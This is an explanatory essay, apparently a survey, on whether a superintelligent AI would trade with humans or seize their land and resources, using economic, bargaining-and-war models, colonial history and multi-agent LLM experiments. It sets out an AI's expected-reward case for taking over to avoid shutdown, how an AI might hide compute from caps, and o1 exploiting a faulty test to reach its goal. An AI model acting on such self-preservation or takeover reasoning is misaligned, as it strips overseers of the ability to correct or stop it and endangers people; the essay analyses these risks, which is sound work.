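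In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that some ASIs would not be satisfied with a limited amount of resources. One is that companies want systems that do more. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. Another reason is that training AIs on harder problems makes them more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program to get a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault that let it control the test's software, then started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. This is good evidence of persistence, but o1's goal was satiable, since it needed only one secret text.

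Yudkowsky also argues that training may give an AI a hundred different desires, and that a single insatiable one would give it a use for all the resources the others left over. With only 20 desires, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one would be is 88 percent. But the same training could produce a desire to leave living things alone.

A satiable goal might not keep an AI's demand for resources small. An AI that only has to reach some target could do so by building a second AI that never stops. Yudkowsky mentions this danger, as do Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Rivalry could also increase an AI's demand for resources. If the archive's keeper fears a rival with 100 megawatts, it may want 100 megawatts for defence, although the archive needs only one. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the far future of AI, argues that competing AIs would have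 a strong incentive to turn as much of the Sun as they can into machines.

### Whether space is big enough for both

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful AIs would leave humans alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI can use both the asteroid belt and the Earth, and would leave the Earth alone only if its resources weren't worth taking. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in plants and other biomass.

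Yudkowsky likewise uses a comparison with Arnault's fortune to argue that an ASI that wants all the energy it can get and does not care about humans would not give up even the 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Leaving a gap for Earth among its solar collectors would probably mean giving up somewhat more light than that, since Earth moves and the collectors would have to stay out of its way.

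A gap would not be enough if an ASI wanted the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* argues that computers need energy far more as a material than as fuel, because the physical limits on memory and speed depend on how much mass-energy a computer contains. The Sun has most of the mass within four light-years. The essay predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. It gives reasons for this prediction but no detailed engineering plan.

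But because Earth receives such a small share of the Sun's output, an ASI that cares about humans only slightly might spare them. Suppose using the Sun's entire output is worth a billion points to an ASI. Earth's sunlight is then worth about 0.45 points, so the ASI will leave it alone if it values doing so at even 1 point. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, because it may also care modestly about the people who live in them.

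Sparing humans takes this small a share of an ASI's resources only once the ASI has expanded into space. The table compares two ways of sparing them: providing the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on, and leaving Earth all its sunlight.

| Energy the ASI could otherwise use | Share given up to supply 800 gigawatts | Share given up to leave Earth its sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 gigawatts, roughly what the world uses today | 1 part in 25 | – |
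| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1 part in 220,000 | all of it |
| The Sun's entire output | 1 part in 480 trillion | 1 part in 2.2 billion |

Growing crops takes far more energy than the food contains, so feeding people on farms would take more energy than the middle column shows. For an ASI that began on Earth, sparing humans would therefore take the largest share of its resources at first, when it had the least. If it cared about humans only very slightly, it might take the farmland before it could harness the Sun's output.

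An ASI that cares slightly about humans might also care about the wrong thing. If it wanted only for the species to survive, it could keep a few thousand people in a sealed habitat and use the rest of the planet. The hopeful argument works only if the ASI wants people to go on living roughly as they do now, and that wish must be stronger the more the ASI could gain by using the resources for something else.

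Barnett, who expects AI to push wages down, also argues that an AI that does not need humans has less reason to harm them. A mine owner who depends on workers may force them to work, but has no reason to if robots can do the job. An ASI that does not need human labour might still have reason to harm people, however, if it wants the land they live on or fears that they will build a rival.

### How AI agents behave when resources run short

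Researchers have tested how today's language models share limited resources. In GovSim, an early experiment from 2024, groups of AI agents drew on a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve it. The 2026 paper also compares how agents use a shared energy reserve when energy is scarce and when it is abundant. It describes their overuse as self-defeating and attributes it to poor coordination.

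The games often reward each agent for taking more than is good for the group. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 10. The game triples whatever is left and divides it equally. If nobody takes anything, each player gets 30. A player who takes 10 while the others take nothing gets 37, but if everyone takes 10, each gets only 10.

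*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which agents harvest a resource that grows back, such as a forest. Cooperators take half as much as defectors. If every agent cooperates, a full forest of 100 trees loses 50 and grows back to 100. If only half the agents cooperate, it shrinks to about 63 trees after one round, 42 after two and 29 after three. If none cooperate, it disappears in one round and never recovers. By the game's formula, the forest survives in the long run only if more than two-thirds of the agents cooperate.

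More reasoning does not necessarily make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games, in which players can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Models trained to reason before answering became free-riders, giving little while benefiting from other players' contributions. Humans in such games typically contribute a lot at first and less over repeated rounds.

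These experiments can show how a model responds to a particular reward, but they are poor evidence of what it would want without one. The researchers choose the payoffs, so an agent that takes 10 units may only be trying to win the game, or may have made a mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate preferences from errors. It pairs a model with a scripted partner for one to five rounds, in games that include a resource that collapses permanently if the two players take too much. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) varies how much of a common resource the agents start with and what information they can give their neighbours, in a game that all players lose if they completely erode the biosphere.

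An ASI would probably make fewer mistakes and might coordinate far better with other AIs, but that would not necessarily help humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that AIs that each serve their own user faithfully can still come into conflict if the users' interests diverge. The agents in these games depend on the resource they are using up, so a smarter agent has a reason to preserve it. ASIs would not depend on farmland in this way, and they could cooperate perfectly with one another and still cover it with solar panels.

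## When taking pays more than trading

An ASI that wanted farmland for its solar panels could buy it from the owners or seize it. Police and courts discourage predation (taking resources from others without paying), but they might be unable to stop an ASI. Economists have long modelled how people behave when nobody enforces ownership. The economist Henry Thompson applied some of these models to an ASI and concluded that it would usually leave humans something.

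### Producing and fighting

People can make a living by producing things to exchange or by taking what others have produced. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, complained that economists had studied production and exchange almost exclusively. Taking need not be violent, and he included strikes and lawsuits. Even people who never take anything have to use some of their resources to protect what they make.

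Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out a simple version of Hirshleifer's model. Two sides each divide their resources between weapons ("guns") and useful goods ("butter"), then compete for all the butter. Side 1's share is G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m), where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' guns and m measures how decisive fighting is. A side with twice as many guns as its opponent gets two-thirds of the butter if m is 1, and 94 percent if m is 4. The share can represent a side's chance of winning a war or what it gets in a settlement under the threat of war.

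The more productive side gives up more butter for each gun, so it tends to build fewer guns. Suppose an ASI and humans each have 100 units of resources. The ASI can turn each unit into 4 units of butter, and humans can turn each into 1. If m is 1 and both sides' guns are equally good, the ASI puts about 42 units into guns and humans put in about 83. Humans get two-thirds of the butter, or 167 units, compared with 100 if nobody fought. Hirshleifer (1991) describes a related result in *The Paradox of Power*, in which poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight hard.

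This is comparative advantage again, with fighting as one of the goods. But an ASI would also be better at fighting. If each unit it put into guns were worth 100 of the humans' units, humans would put everything they had into guns. The ASI would put in about 9 units and keep 90 percent of the butter, which leaves humans with 36 units instead of 100. In this example, humans can get more than half of the butter only if the ASI's lead in production is larger than its lead in fighting. (Such all-out effort also occurs in other models. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, find that an attacker may spend everything on conflict and produce nothing.)

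Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that this mixture of producing and fighting lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above what each side needs to survive. Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006) finds instead that, for groups whose members have to be motivated individually, the mixture can last even when fighting is very decisive. Humans are such a group, but an ASI whose copies all share one goal might not be, so it is unclear whether Hausken's result would apply.

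### The jungle

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) study a "jungle" economy like the one in Gans's argument, except that nobody has to spend resources on guns to be strong. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest chooses from the rest, and so on. They prove that under standard assumptions the result is efficient, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Economists often praise markets for the same property.

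Suppose an ASI and humans share a jungle with 100 units of energy. If the ASI can use only 30, humans keep 70. If it can use all 100, humans get nothing. This outcome is also efficient, because any energy given to humans would have to come from the ASI. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that everyone's capacity to consume is limited. That is reasonable for people, who can eat only so much, but not for an ASI with an insatiable goal. Such an ASI would take everything, as in Gans's example.

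A jungle can also be peaceful. Rubinstein remarks that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker party may hand over its goods without resistance.

### Models that start from extinction

Thompson points out that most economists who write about extinction from AI assume that a misaligned ASI would harm humans. For example, Charles Jones asked in 2024 how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In 2025 he estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

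Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare several futures, including one in which humans die out soon after an AI takeover and one in which they die out later. They find that a benevolent planner would pay a lot to avoid these risks, and may prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero. They give reasons to expect a conflict, such as the AI's need for energy and raw materials, but they treat extinction as a given scenario and don't model an AI choosing between killing people and trading with them.

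Such models can help a government decide how much to spend on safety if it already has an estimate of the danger. They can't show whether an ASI would gain by harming anyone, which Thompson tries to work out.

### Punishment and escape

Thompson's ASI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, for instance to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. At first the government is strong enough to punish theft by taking back the zinc and cutting off some of the ASI's electricity or computing power, but it will do so only if punishment costs less than the theft. If the ASI wants zinc worth 50 units and punishing the theft would cost 30, it expects the government to act, so it buys the zinc. If punishment would cost 80, the ASI steals the zinc because it expects the government not to act.

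The ASI could still steal 20 units at a time, because no single theft would be worth spending 30 units to punish. A government might punish small thefts anyway to discourage later ones, but Thompson's model of this stage includes only one theft.

Thompson then supposes that the ASI is too strong to punish but that equally strong ASIs control the neighbouring areas. Humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local ASI may therefore "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It doesn't limit what the local ASI takes if the ASIs collude, as Thompson acknowledges, or if no rival would take less.

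What the ASI wants also matters. An ASI that needs miners loses income if they leave, but one that wants the land under their town would benefit, because the land stays behind.

### The settled bandit

If a single ASI controls everything, humans have nowhere to go. Thompson uses an idea from the economist Mancur Olson to argue that even this ASI would have a reason for restraint. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why people in 1920s China would prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily every year to bandits who robbed them and left. He answers that a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out benefits from the next harvest, so he protects people and leaves them enough to make planting worthwhile. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

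Let S be what the ASI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s what it can take in each later year, and T the yearly tax it could collect instead. Its discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next year relative to this one. The two policies are then worth:

- Taxing for ever: T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)
- Plundering: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ)

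Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good if T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs. This can be rearranged as:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the ASI gives up this year by not taking everything. Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, because people who have just lost everything produce very little. The ASI then taxes rather than plunders if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and plundering 190.

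Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. Some AI safety researchers want AIs to care only about the near future, so that the AIs have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson argues that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have less reason than a patient one to leave people anything.

Patience also depends on how secure the ASI is. Olson notes that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will confiscate any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in the meantime. An ASI that cared about next year as much as this one, but saw a 40 percent chance of being shut down each year, would have an effective δ of 0.6, which is low enough that it would plunder given the numbers above.

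The return on investment matters in the same way. If an ASI could make seized resources grow by more than 50 percent a year, it would end up with more by plundering at once, however patient it was. If they grew by 18 percent a year, as output does in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, δ would be about 0.85 and the ASI would still end up with more by taxing.

Being taxed could be very unpleasant. Olson's ruler raises the tax until a further rise would reduce his revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 units without a tax and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. The ruler then collects the most at a rate of 50 percent, where people produce 50 units, hand over 25 and keep 25. Thompson accepts that slavery fits the same model, with an owner who provides food, medicine and education as far as these increase output. An ASI might commit to a fixed tax so that people felt safe enough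 to produce more, but they would have to believe that it would keep its word.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises two doubts about Olson's theory. Rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue. A settled ruler also has more to lose than a passing bandit, so he may resist reforms that would make his people richer and freer because he fears they would overthrow him. Similarly, an ASI might keep humans poorer than the tax model predicts if it feared that prosperous humans could build a rival to it.

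### When the land is worth more than the tax

Thompson's result assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. Assuming that T is larger than s is reasonable if the zinc comes from human effort, since people who expect to lose everything will stop making much of it. Thompson adds that comparative advantage would give an ASI a reason to leave such work to humans. But an ASI might be able to replace the workers with simple machines that need little computing power, or put their land to another use. Then s, the yearly take after plunder, would be much larger.

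The next table keeps S at 100 and T at 40.

| Yearly take after plunder (s) | Lowest δ at which the ASI taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 | none |
| 60 | none |

When s reaches 40, plunder brings in as much as the tax in every later year, and the ASI also keeps the larger first haul, so no amount of patience protects humans. If s is 60, the advantage of plundering over taxing grows with the ASI's patience, from 80 units at a δ of 0.5 to 240 at 0.9.

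Replacing people may be expensive at first. Suppose the ASI has to spend 500 units on machines in the first year, for a net loss of 400. After that, it earns 60 a year. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and replacing the humans only 140. At 0.99, taxing is worth 4,000 and replacing them 5,540. Replacing them becomes worth more than taxing them when δ passes about 0.96. This reverses Thompson's result, because here the ASI gets rid of the humans only if it is patient enough.

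Whether s would exceed T depends on how much people need to live on. In the long run, a tax can't take more than people produce beyond their own needs. If the farmers in a valley grow 70 units of crops and need 30 to live, the ASI can collect at most 40. If machines could grow the same 70 units and use 10 for upkeep, the ASI would get 60 without the farmers. An ASI could presumably design machines that farm better than people, but those machines would also need low upkeep.

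Olson makes a similar point about hunter-gatherers. He writes that they had little or no reason to keep slaves because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. Olson's rancher likewise looks after his cattle only as long as cattle are the best use of the land.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't punish the ASI, they can't escape, and the ASI is impatient. But if s is larger than T, the first two are enough. For the ASI to prefer trading to taking, what humans produce must also be worth more to it than what it could get from the land, energy and materials they use.

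Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing from humans and says it would have little reason to steal from them. But it might still want their land, which is also the objection to Barnett's similar argument. If the ASI harmed humans in other ways, such as by polluting, Thompson thinks they might pay it to stop. However, they could pay it only with something it values, and their land might be the only such thing they have.

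### Paying in advance

Thompson last considers an ASI that gets only one chance to take things from humans, perhaps because many ASIs have weak claims on the same people. Such an ASI has no reason to preserve a tax base. Thompson argues that humans could still protect themselves by producing only enough to live on and demanding payment before they produce more.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of traders, usually about 70 or 80 people, travelled inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. They were often better armed than the villagers who supplied these goods, partly because the villagers could get guns only from the traders. A village with a large stock of ivory was worth robbing, so villagers kept their stocks low and sold on credit. The traders handed over cloth, tobacco and alcohol, then waited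 months or even years for the goods.

Leeson relies on reports by about 20 European travellers. He argues that debt also gave traders a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from attacking them. But credit did little to protect people whom traders wanted as slaves, since a village can leave its ivory uncollected but can't do the same with its people. He notes that the reports rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when the slave trade was more important, and often mention it in the second half.

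In Thompson's version, an ASI gains E from trading with humans, or I from ignoring them and doing something else. It has to wait for the gain from trade, which it discounts by a factor β, so it pays in advance if β ≥ I/E. If E is 40 and I is 30, it pays when β is at least 0.75. If it is less patient and β is lower, it ignores the humans, who go on living at subsistence.

This doesn't really describe an ASI with no long-term stake. An ASI will pay now for zinc next year only if it cares about next year and expects to still be in a position to collect. And if there are many competing ASIs, another might take the zinc first. Leeson thinks caravans rarely managed to take goods meant for another caravan, since they would have had to know when a village had them ready. An ASI could probably find this out by watching every mine.

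The ASI might also take back its payment. Villagers soon used up the tobacco and alcohol they were paid, but an ASI that paid in solar panels could take them back later. Thompson also assumes that robbing people who live at subsistence brings in less than ignoring them. That may be true if the ASI wants zinc that they haven't mined yet, but it could still take the ore and the land. If those are worth 60 to the ASI, it will take them instead of paying for a trade worth 40.

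Finally, humans have to be able to withhold their work. An ASI that can threaten people or hold them captive may be able to force them to work. Hunting elephants in a distant forest is hard to supervise, which would have made force less useful to the caravans. An ASI could supervise most human work closely, so humans may be more like the people the caravans enslaved than like the villagers.

### Furs, silver and cotton land

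The European colonisation of the Americas is a rough test of these models, because Europeans both traded with Native Americans and took their land. They traded most readily for things that Native Americans could more easily produce. Hunters who knew the country supplied beaver pelts in the north and deerskins in the south-east, and killing these hunters or driving them out would have cut off the supply. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, bought furs from Indigenous trappers for about two centuries. In Massachusetts, shell beads called wampum were legal currency for a time.

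The Spanish in Peru wanted labour for their silver mines, so from the 1570s the colonial government drafted men from Andean villages to work at Potosí, where many died. It also collected tribute from the villages and let them keep some of their land, partly because it needed them to go on supplying workers and tribute. The colonial government was close to Olson's settled bandit, and it shows how brutal such a ruler can be.

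Settlers who wanted farmland needed its owners much less. They could work the land themselves or force enslaved Africans to do it, so in Thompson's terms s was high. Colonists bought large areas, but often from sellers who had reason to fear losing the land anyway.

In the south-eastern United States, conditions first favored trading with Native Americans and later favored taking their land. The Creek and Cherokee sold deerskins to the British for much of the eighteenth century. By the early nineteenth century, deer had become scarce and the spread of cotton had made the land far more valuable. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west. Thousands died. Many Cherokee were farmers by then, so the government could have collected taxes from them over time, but it chose to give their land to settlers.

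Rival empires had given Native nations some protection, much as Thompson's model of competing ASIs would predict. While Britain, France and Spain competed for allies and furs, Native leaders could bargain with one empire against another. By the 1820s France and Spain had given up their claims east of the Mississippi, and Britain no longer armed its former allies there. Native nations there had therefore lost most of this leverage before removal began.

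Who paid for the fighting also mattered. In 1763 the British government banned settlement west of the Appalachians, partly to protect the fur trade and avoid another expensive war. Many settlers ignored the ban because they would get the land while the government paid most of the cost of defending it. Britain had something like the interest in the whole territory that Olson describes, but it could not control the settlers.

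The models leave out disease and moral opposition. European diseases killed a very large part of the Native population, which left fewer people to trade with or tax, and fewer who could resist. Some Americans opposed removal on moral grounds, so the 1830 act passed the House of Representatives by only a few votes. An ASI that gave human welfare no weight would have no such opponents on its own side, and it would not need settlers to work the land.

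## Why two parties who could make a deal may still fight

An ASI might gain more by taking land than by trading for it, but it would gain even more if the owners gave up the land without a fight. War destroys machines, buildings and lives, so the two sides could share whatever they save by avoiding it. The same is true of states, yet they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fight when they know how destructive war is. He found two convincing answers. The sides may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that both prefer to fighting, which is called a commitment problem.

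### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose an AI and humans dispute some land. The AI would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the fighting would destroy a fraction d of the land's value. On average, war would give the AI a share of p(1 − d) and humans a share of (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer to war any deal that gives the AI more than p(1 − d) and less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the AI's share can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range is always d, because the sides are bargaining over the value that war would destroy. The political scientist Robert Powell uses this version of Fearon's model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

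| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least that humans would accept | Most that the AI would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40 units | 60 units |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8 units | 20.8 units |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99 units | 1.99 units |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.999 units | 1.099 units |

In the last row, a peaceful deal exists, but it leaves humans with about 1 of the original 100 units. Humans have the same chance of winning in the second row, but they do much better there because the AI would lose more by fighting. A weak party's leverage comes mainly from the damage it could do to things the other side wants. The prospect of a war that would kill millions of people but leave the land and power stations intact would make humans more willing to give in, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to offer them more.

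The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity. He excludes much stronger systems because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. He compares this to people stepping on anthills, which can be explained without a theory of bargaining. So the model is more informative about the years before an ASI, when humans might still win a war, than about the ASI itself. A war or settlement in those years might decide what humans own later.

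Sometimes the two sides can't divide what they want. For example, the AI might need all 100 units of land for a single machine and have no use for 60. Powell argues that the sides could still make a deal by drawing lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the destruction. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser might refuse to hand over the land, which is a commitment problem.

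### When the sides disagree about who would win

Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of the land's value. The AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, and humans think they have a 60 percent chance. The AI therefore expects 56 units from a war and humans expect 48. There are only 100 units to divide, so no deal can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

They could try to correct this mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and showing real evidence can be dangerous. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims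 about the quality of its forces. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

A better negotiating procedure can't always solve this problem. Suppose an AI is either strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and only the AI knows which. Humans think there is a 20 percent chance that it is strong. The winner would get all 100 units, but each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units in the fighting. A strong AI can expect 70 units from fighting, so it will refuse any deal that gives it less. If humans give 70 units to any AI that claims to be strong, a weak AI will make the same claim, and humans will always be left with 30, which is less than the 50 they could expect from attacking at once.

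Claiming to be strong has to carry some risk of war, or weak AIs would have reason to bluff. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can remove this risk if war does little enough damage. With these numbers, the chance of war is at least 11 percent. It could fall to zero if war did each side at least 20 units of damage, or if both sides knew how strong the AI was and were unsure only about how much the other would mind fighting. In the second case, a mediator could propose a split that matched their chances of winning, and both would accept.

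Goldstein expects humans and AIs to be especially likely to disagree about each other's strength. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and much of the fighting might be over computer networks rather than territory. Some weapons, such as germs, would harm people but not software. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and even their developers have little insight into how they reach decisions.

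These difficulties make both sides uncertain, but two equally uncertain sides could still agree on the odds. Goldstein gives two reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data. Many people may also assume that an AI will never be more than an obedient tool, and so consider their own victory certain and see no reason to negotiate.

He recommends better tests of AI capabilities, along with war games and research into how AI systems work. But better information does not always make peace more likely. Powell notes that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and became less willing to concede as it became more certain. If a reliable test showed that an AI was about to overtake humanity, people might decide to attack it while they still could.

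### Attacking before the balance shifts

Powell shows that such an attack can be rational even if both sides know everything about each other's strength. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and will have an 80 percent chance from next year on. The disputed land yields 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a steady income worth ten times its yearly amount.

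If humans attack now, they can expect 56 units a year, worth 560 in total. If they wait, they get at best all 100 units this year. From next year the AI could expect 64 units a year by fighting, so it would leave humans no more than 36. Waiting is therefore worth at most 424 in total, so humans attack now.

Both sides would rather have a deal that gave humans 60 units and the AI 40 every year than fight now, when the AI could expect to get only 24. But a year later the AI could get 64 by fighting, so it would have no reason to go on accepting 40. Humans know this, so they wouldn't believe the AI's promise to keep to the deal.

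If both sides are very patient, Powell's condition for war is:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the sudden rise in one side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of everything, a rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys only a twentieth, a rise of just over 5 points is enough. War is more dangerous when it would destroy less, since a smaller rise can start it and the weaker side also gets less in a settlement.

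A slow shift is much easier to survive. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises from 30 to 80 percent by 2 points a year. Humans can keep the peace by giving the AI about 10 units in the first year and gradually more after that, up to 64. The AI always gets as much as it could get by fighting, and humans keep what a war would have destroyed.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a fast shift. AI systems improve predictably when developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. AIs may also speed up the research that makes them more capable. His evidence comes mostly from studies of earlier language models, and progress has been rapid since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant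 model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

That rate doesn't show how quickly an AI's chance of winning a war is rising. A system might become ten times better at long software tasks and still be unable to defend a power station. Or it might find one flaw in a military network that suddenly shifts the balance of power.

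### Bargaining over power itself

Some concessions would change the balance of power between the two sides. An AI that let humans install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who let the AI improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromise on such issues would be unusually hard, because even limited permission to self-improve would allow a limited shift in power to the AI.

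Baliga and Sjöström call one version of this problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. Suppose an AI holds 10 of the world's 100 units of computing power, and the winner of a war would take all 100. The AI's chance of winning is 50 percent plus 0.4 percentage points for every unit it holds, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 units. The AI can therefore expect 44 units from a war. But if humans gave it 44, its chance of winning would rise to almost 68 percent, and it would want more. It would be content only with about 67 units. Humans can expect 36 by fighting at once, so they won't let it have more than 64, which is too few to prevent war.

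This example assumes that the AI can't promise to stay peaceful even for a short time after a concession. If it can, and its strength rises smoothly with its resources, humans may do better by conceding a little at a time. They would eventually give up a great deal, but they would lose less at each step than they would in a war. The danger is a concession that suddenly makes the AI much stronger, such as access to one factory that lets it build everything else it needs.

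The AI could also limit its own growth to reassure humans. Rising states sometimes accept demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to avoid an attack, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why they don't always do this. An AI could similarly accept a cap on its computing power. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities, and humans could also stop developing AI altogether. But a cap works only if people can detect hidden data centres and more efficient programs, and the AI would probably be good at hiding both.

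Guarding against a breach could take so many resources that war looked like the better option. Suppose humans could keep 60 units a year under a settlement but had to use 10 of them to watch the AI. They would be left with 50, less than the 56 they could expect from attacking in the earlier example. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

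An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem, even without a long-term shift in power. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. In Powell's version, attacking first raises a side's chance of winning, and being attacked lowers it by the same amount. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, no peaceful split is safe once that amount exceeds 12.5 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this problem alone causes many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed that striking first was a great advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. With AI, the advantage could be larger if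 a cyberattack could disable the other side before it could respond.

### Why a limited war might not stay limited

Even enemies usually observe some limits, such as sparing cities, avoiding nuclear weapons or keeping the fighting within one country. Goldstein describes this as a choice in which each side wants to match the other. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

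Enemies can reach this kind of trust without talking if some limit is obvious to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a limit a focal point, and gave the example of a shoreline, where an army can visibly stop. Many of these limits depend on both sides having something similar to lose. A country may spare enemy civilians so that its enemy will spare its own. But an AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be in human cities, where people couldn't attack them without killing people living nearby.

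A lack of focal points could make a war far worse, though it doesn't explain why one would start. Goldstein suggests creating focal points in advance, for instance by giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. Such a list would deter an AI only if it cared about losing the cluster, and an AI with copies in a thousand places might not.

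### An AI that expects humans to switch it off

An AI could attack because it fears what humans will do, just as humans in the earlier example attack because they fear what the AI will become. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward per time step for as long as it runs. At each step, there is a fixed chance that humans will shut it down for good. The AI can instead take over, which means a one-time loss but permanently removes that risk.

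Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step. If it cooperates, its expected reward is 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. If it takes over, it misses one step of reward and then collects the rest, which is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 99. It therefore gains by taking over if any further losses from doing so are less than about 48.75 steps of reward. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the limit is only about 3.7 steps. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not take over even if there were no further losses, because it would lose more by missing a step of reward than it would gain by removing the risk of shutdown.

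Patience makes fighting more attractive here, whereas in Thompson's argument it led an ASI to tax humans instead of plundering them, because the ASI valued later payments. Baliga and Sjöström explain a similar contrast. Patience helps two sides cooperate when they will keep meeting, because each can punish the other later. But if one side can eliminate the other, patience makes the permanent gain from doing so look large compared with the one-time losses from a war.

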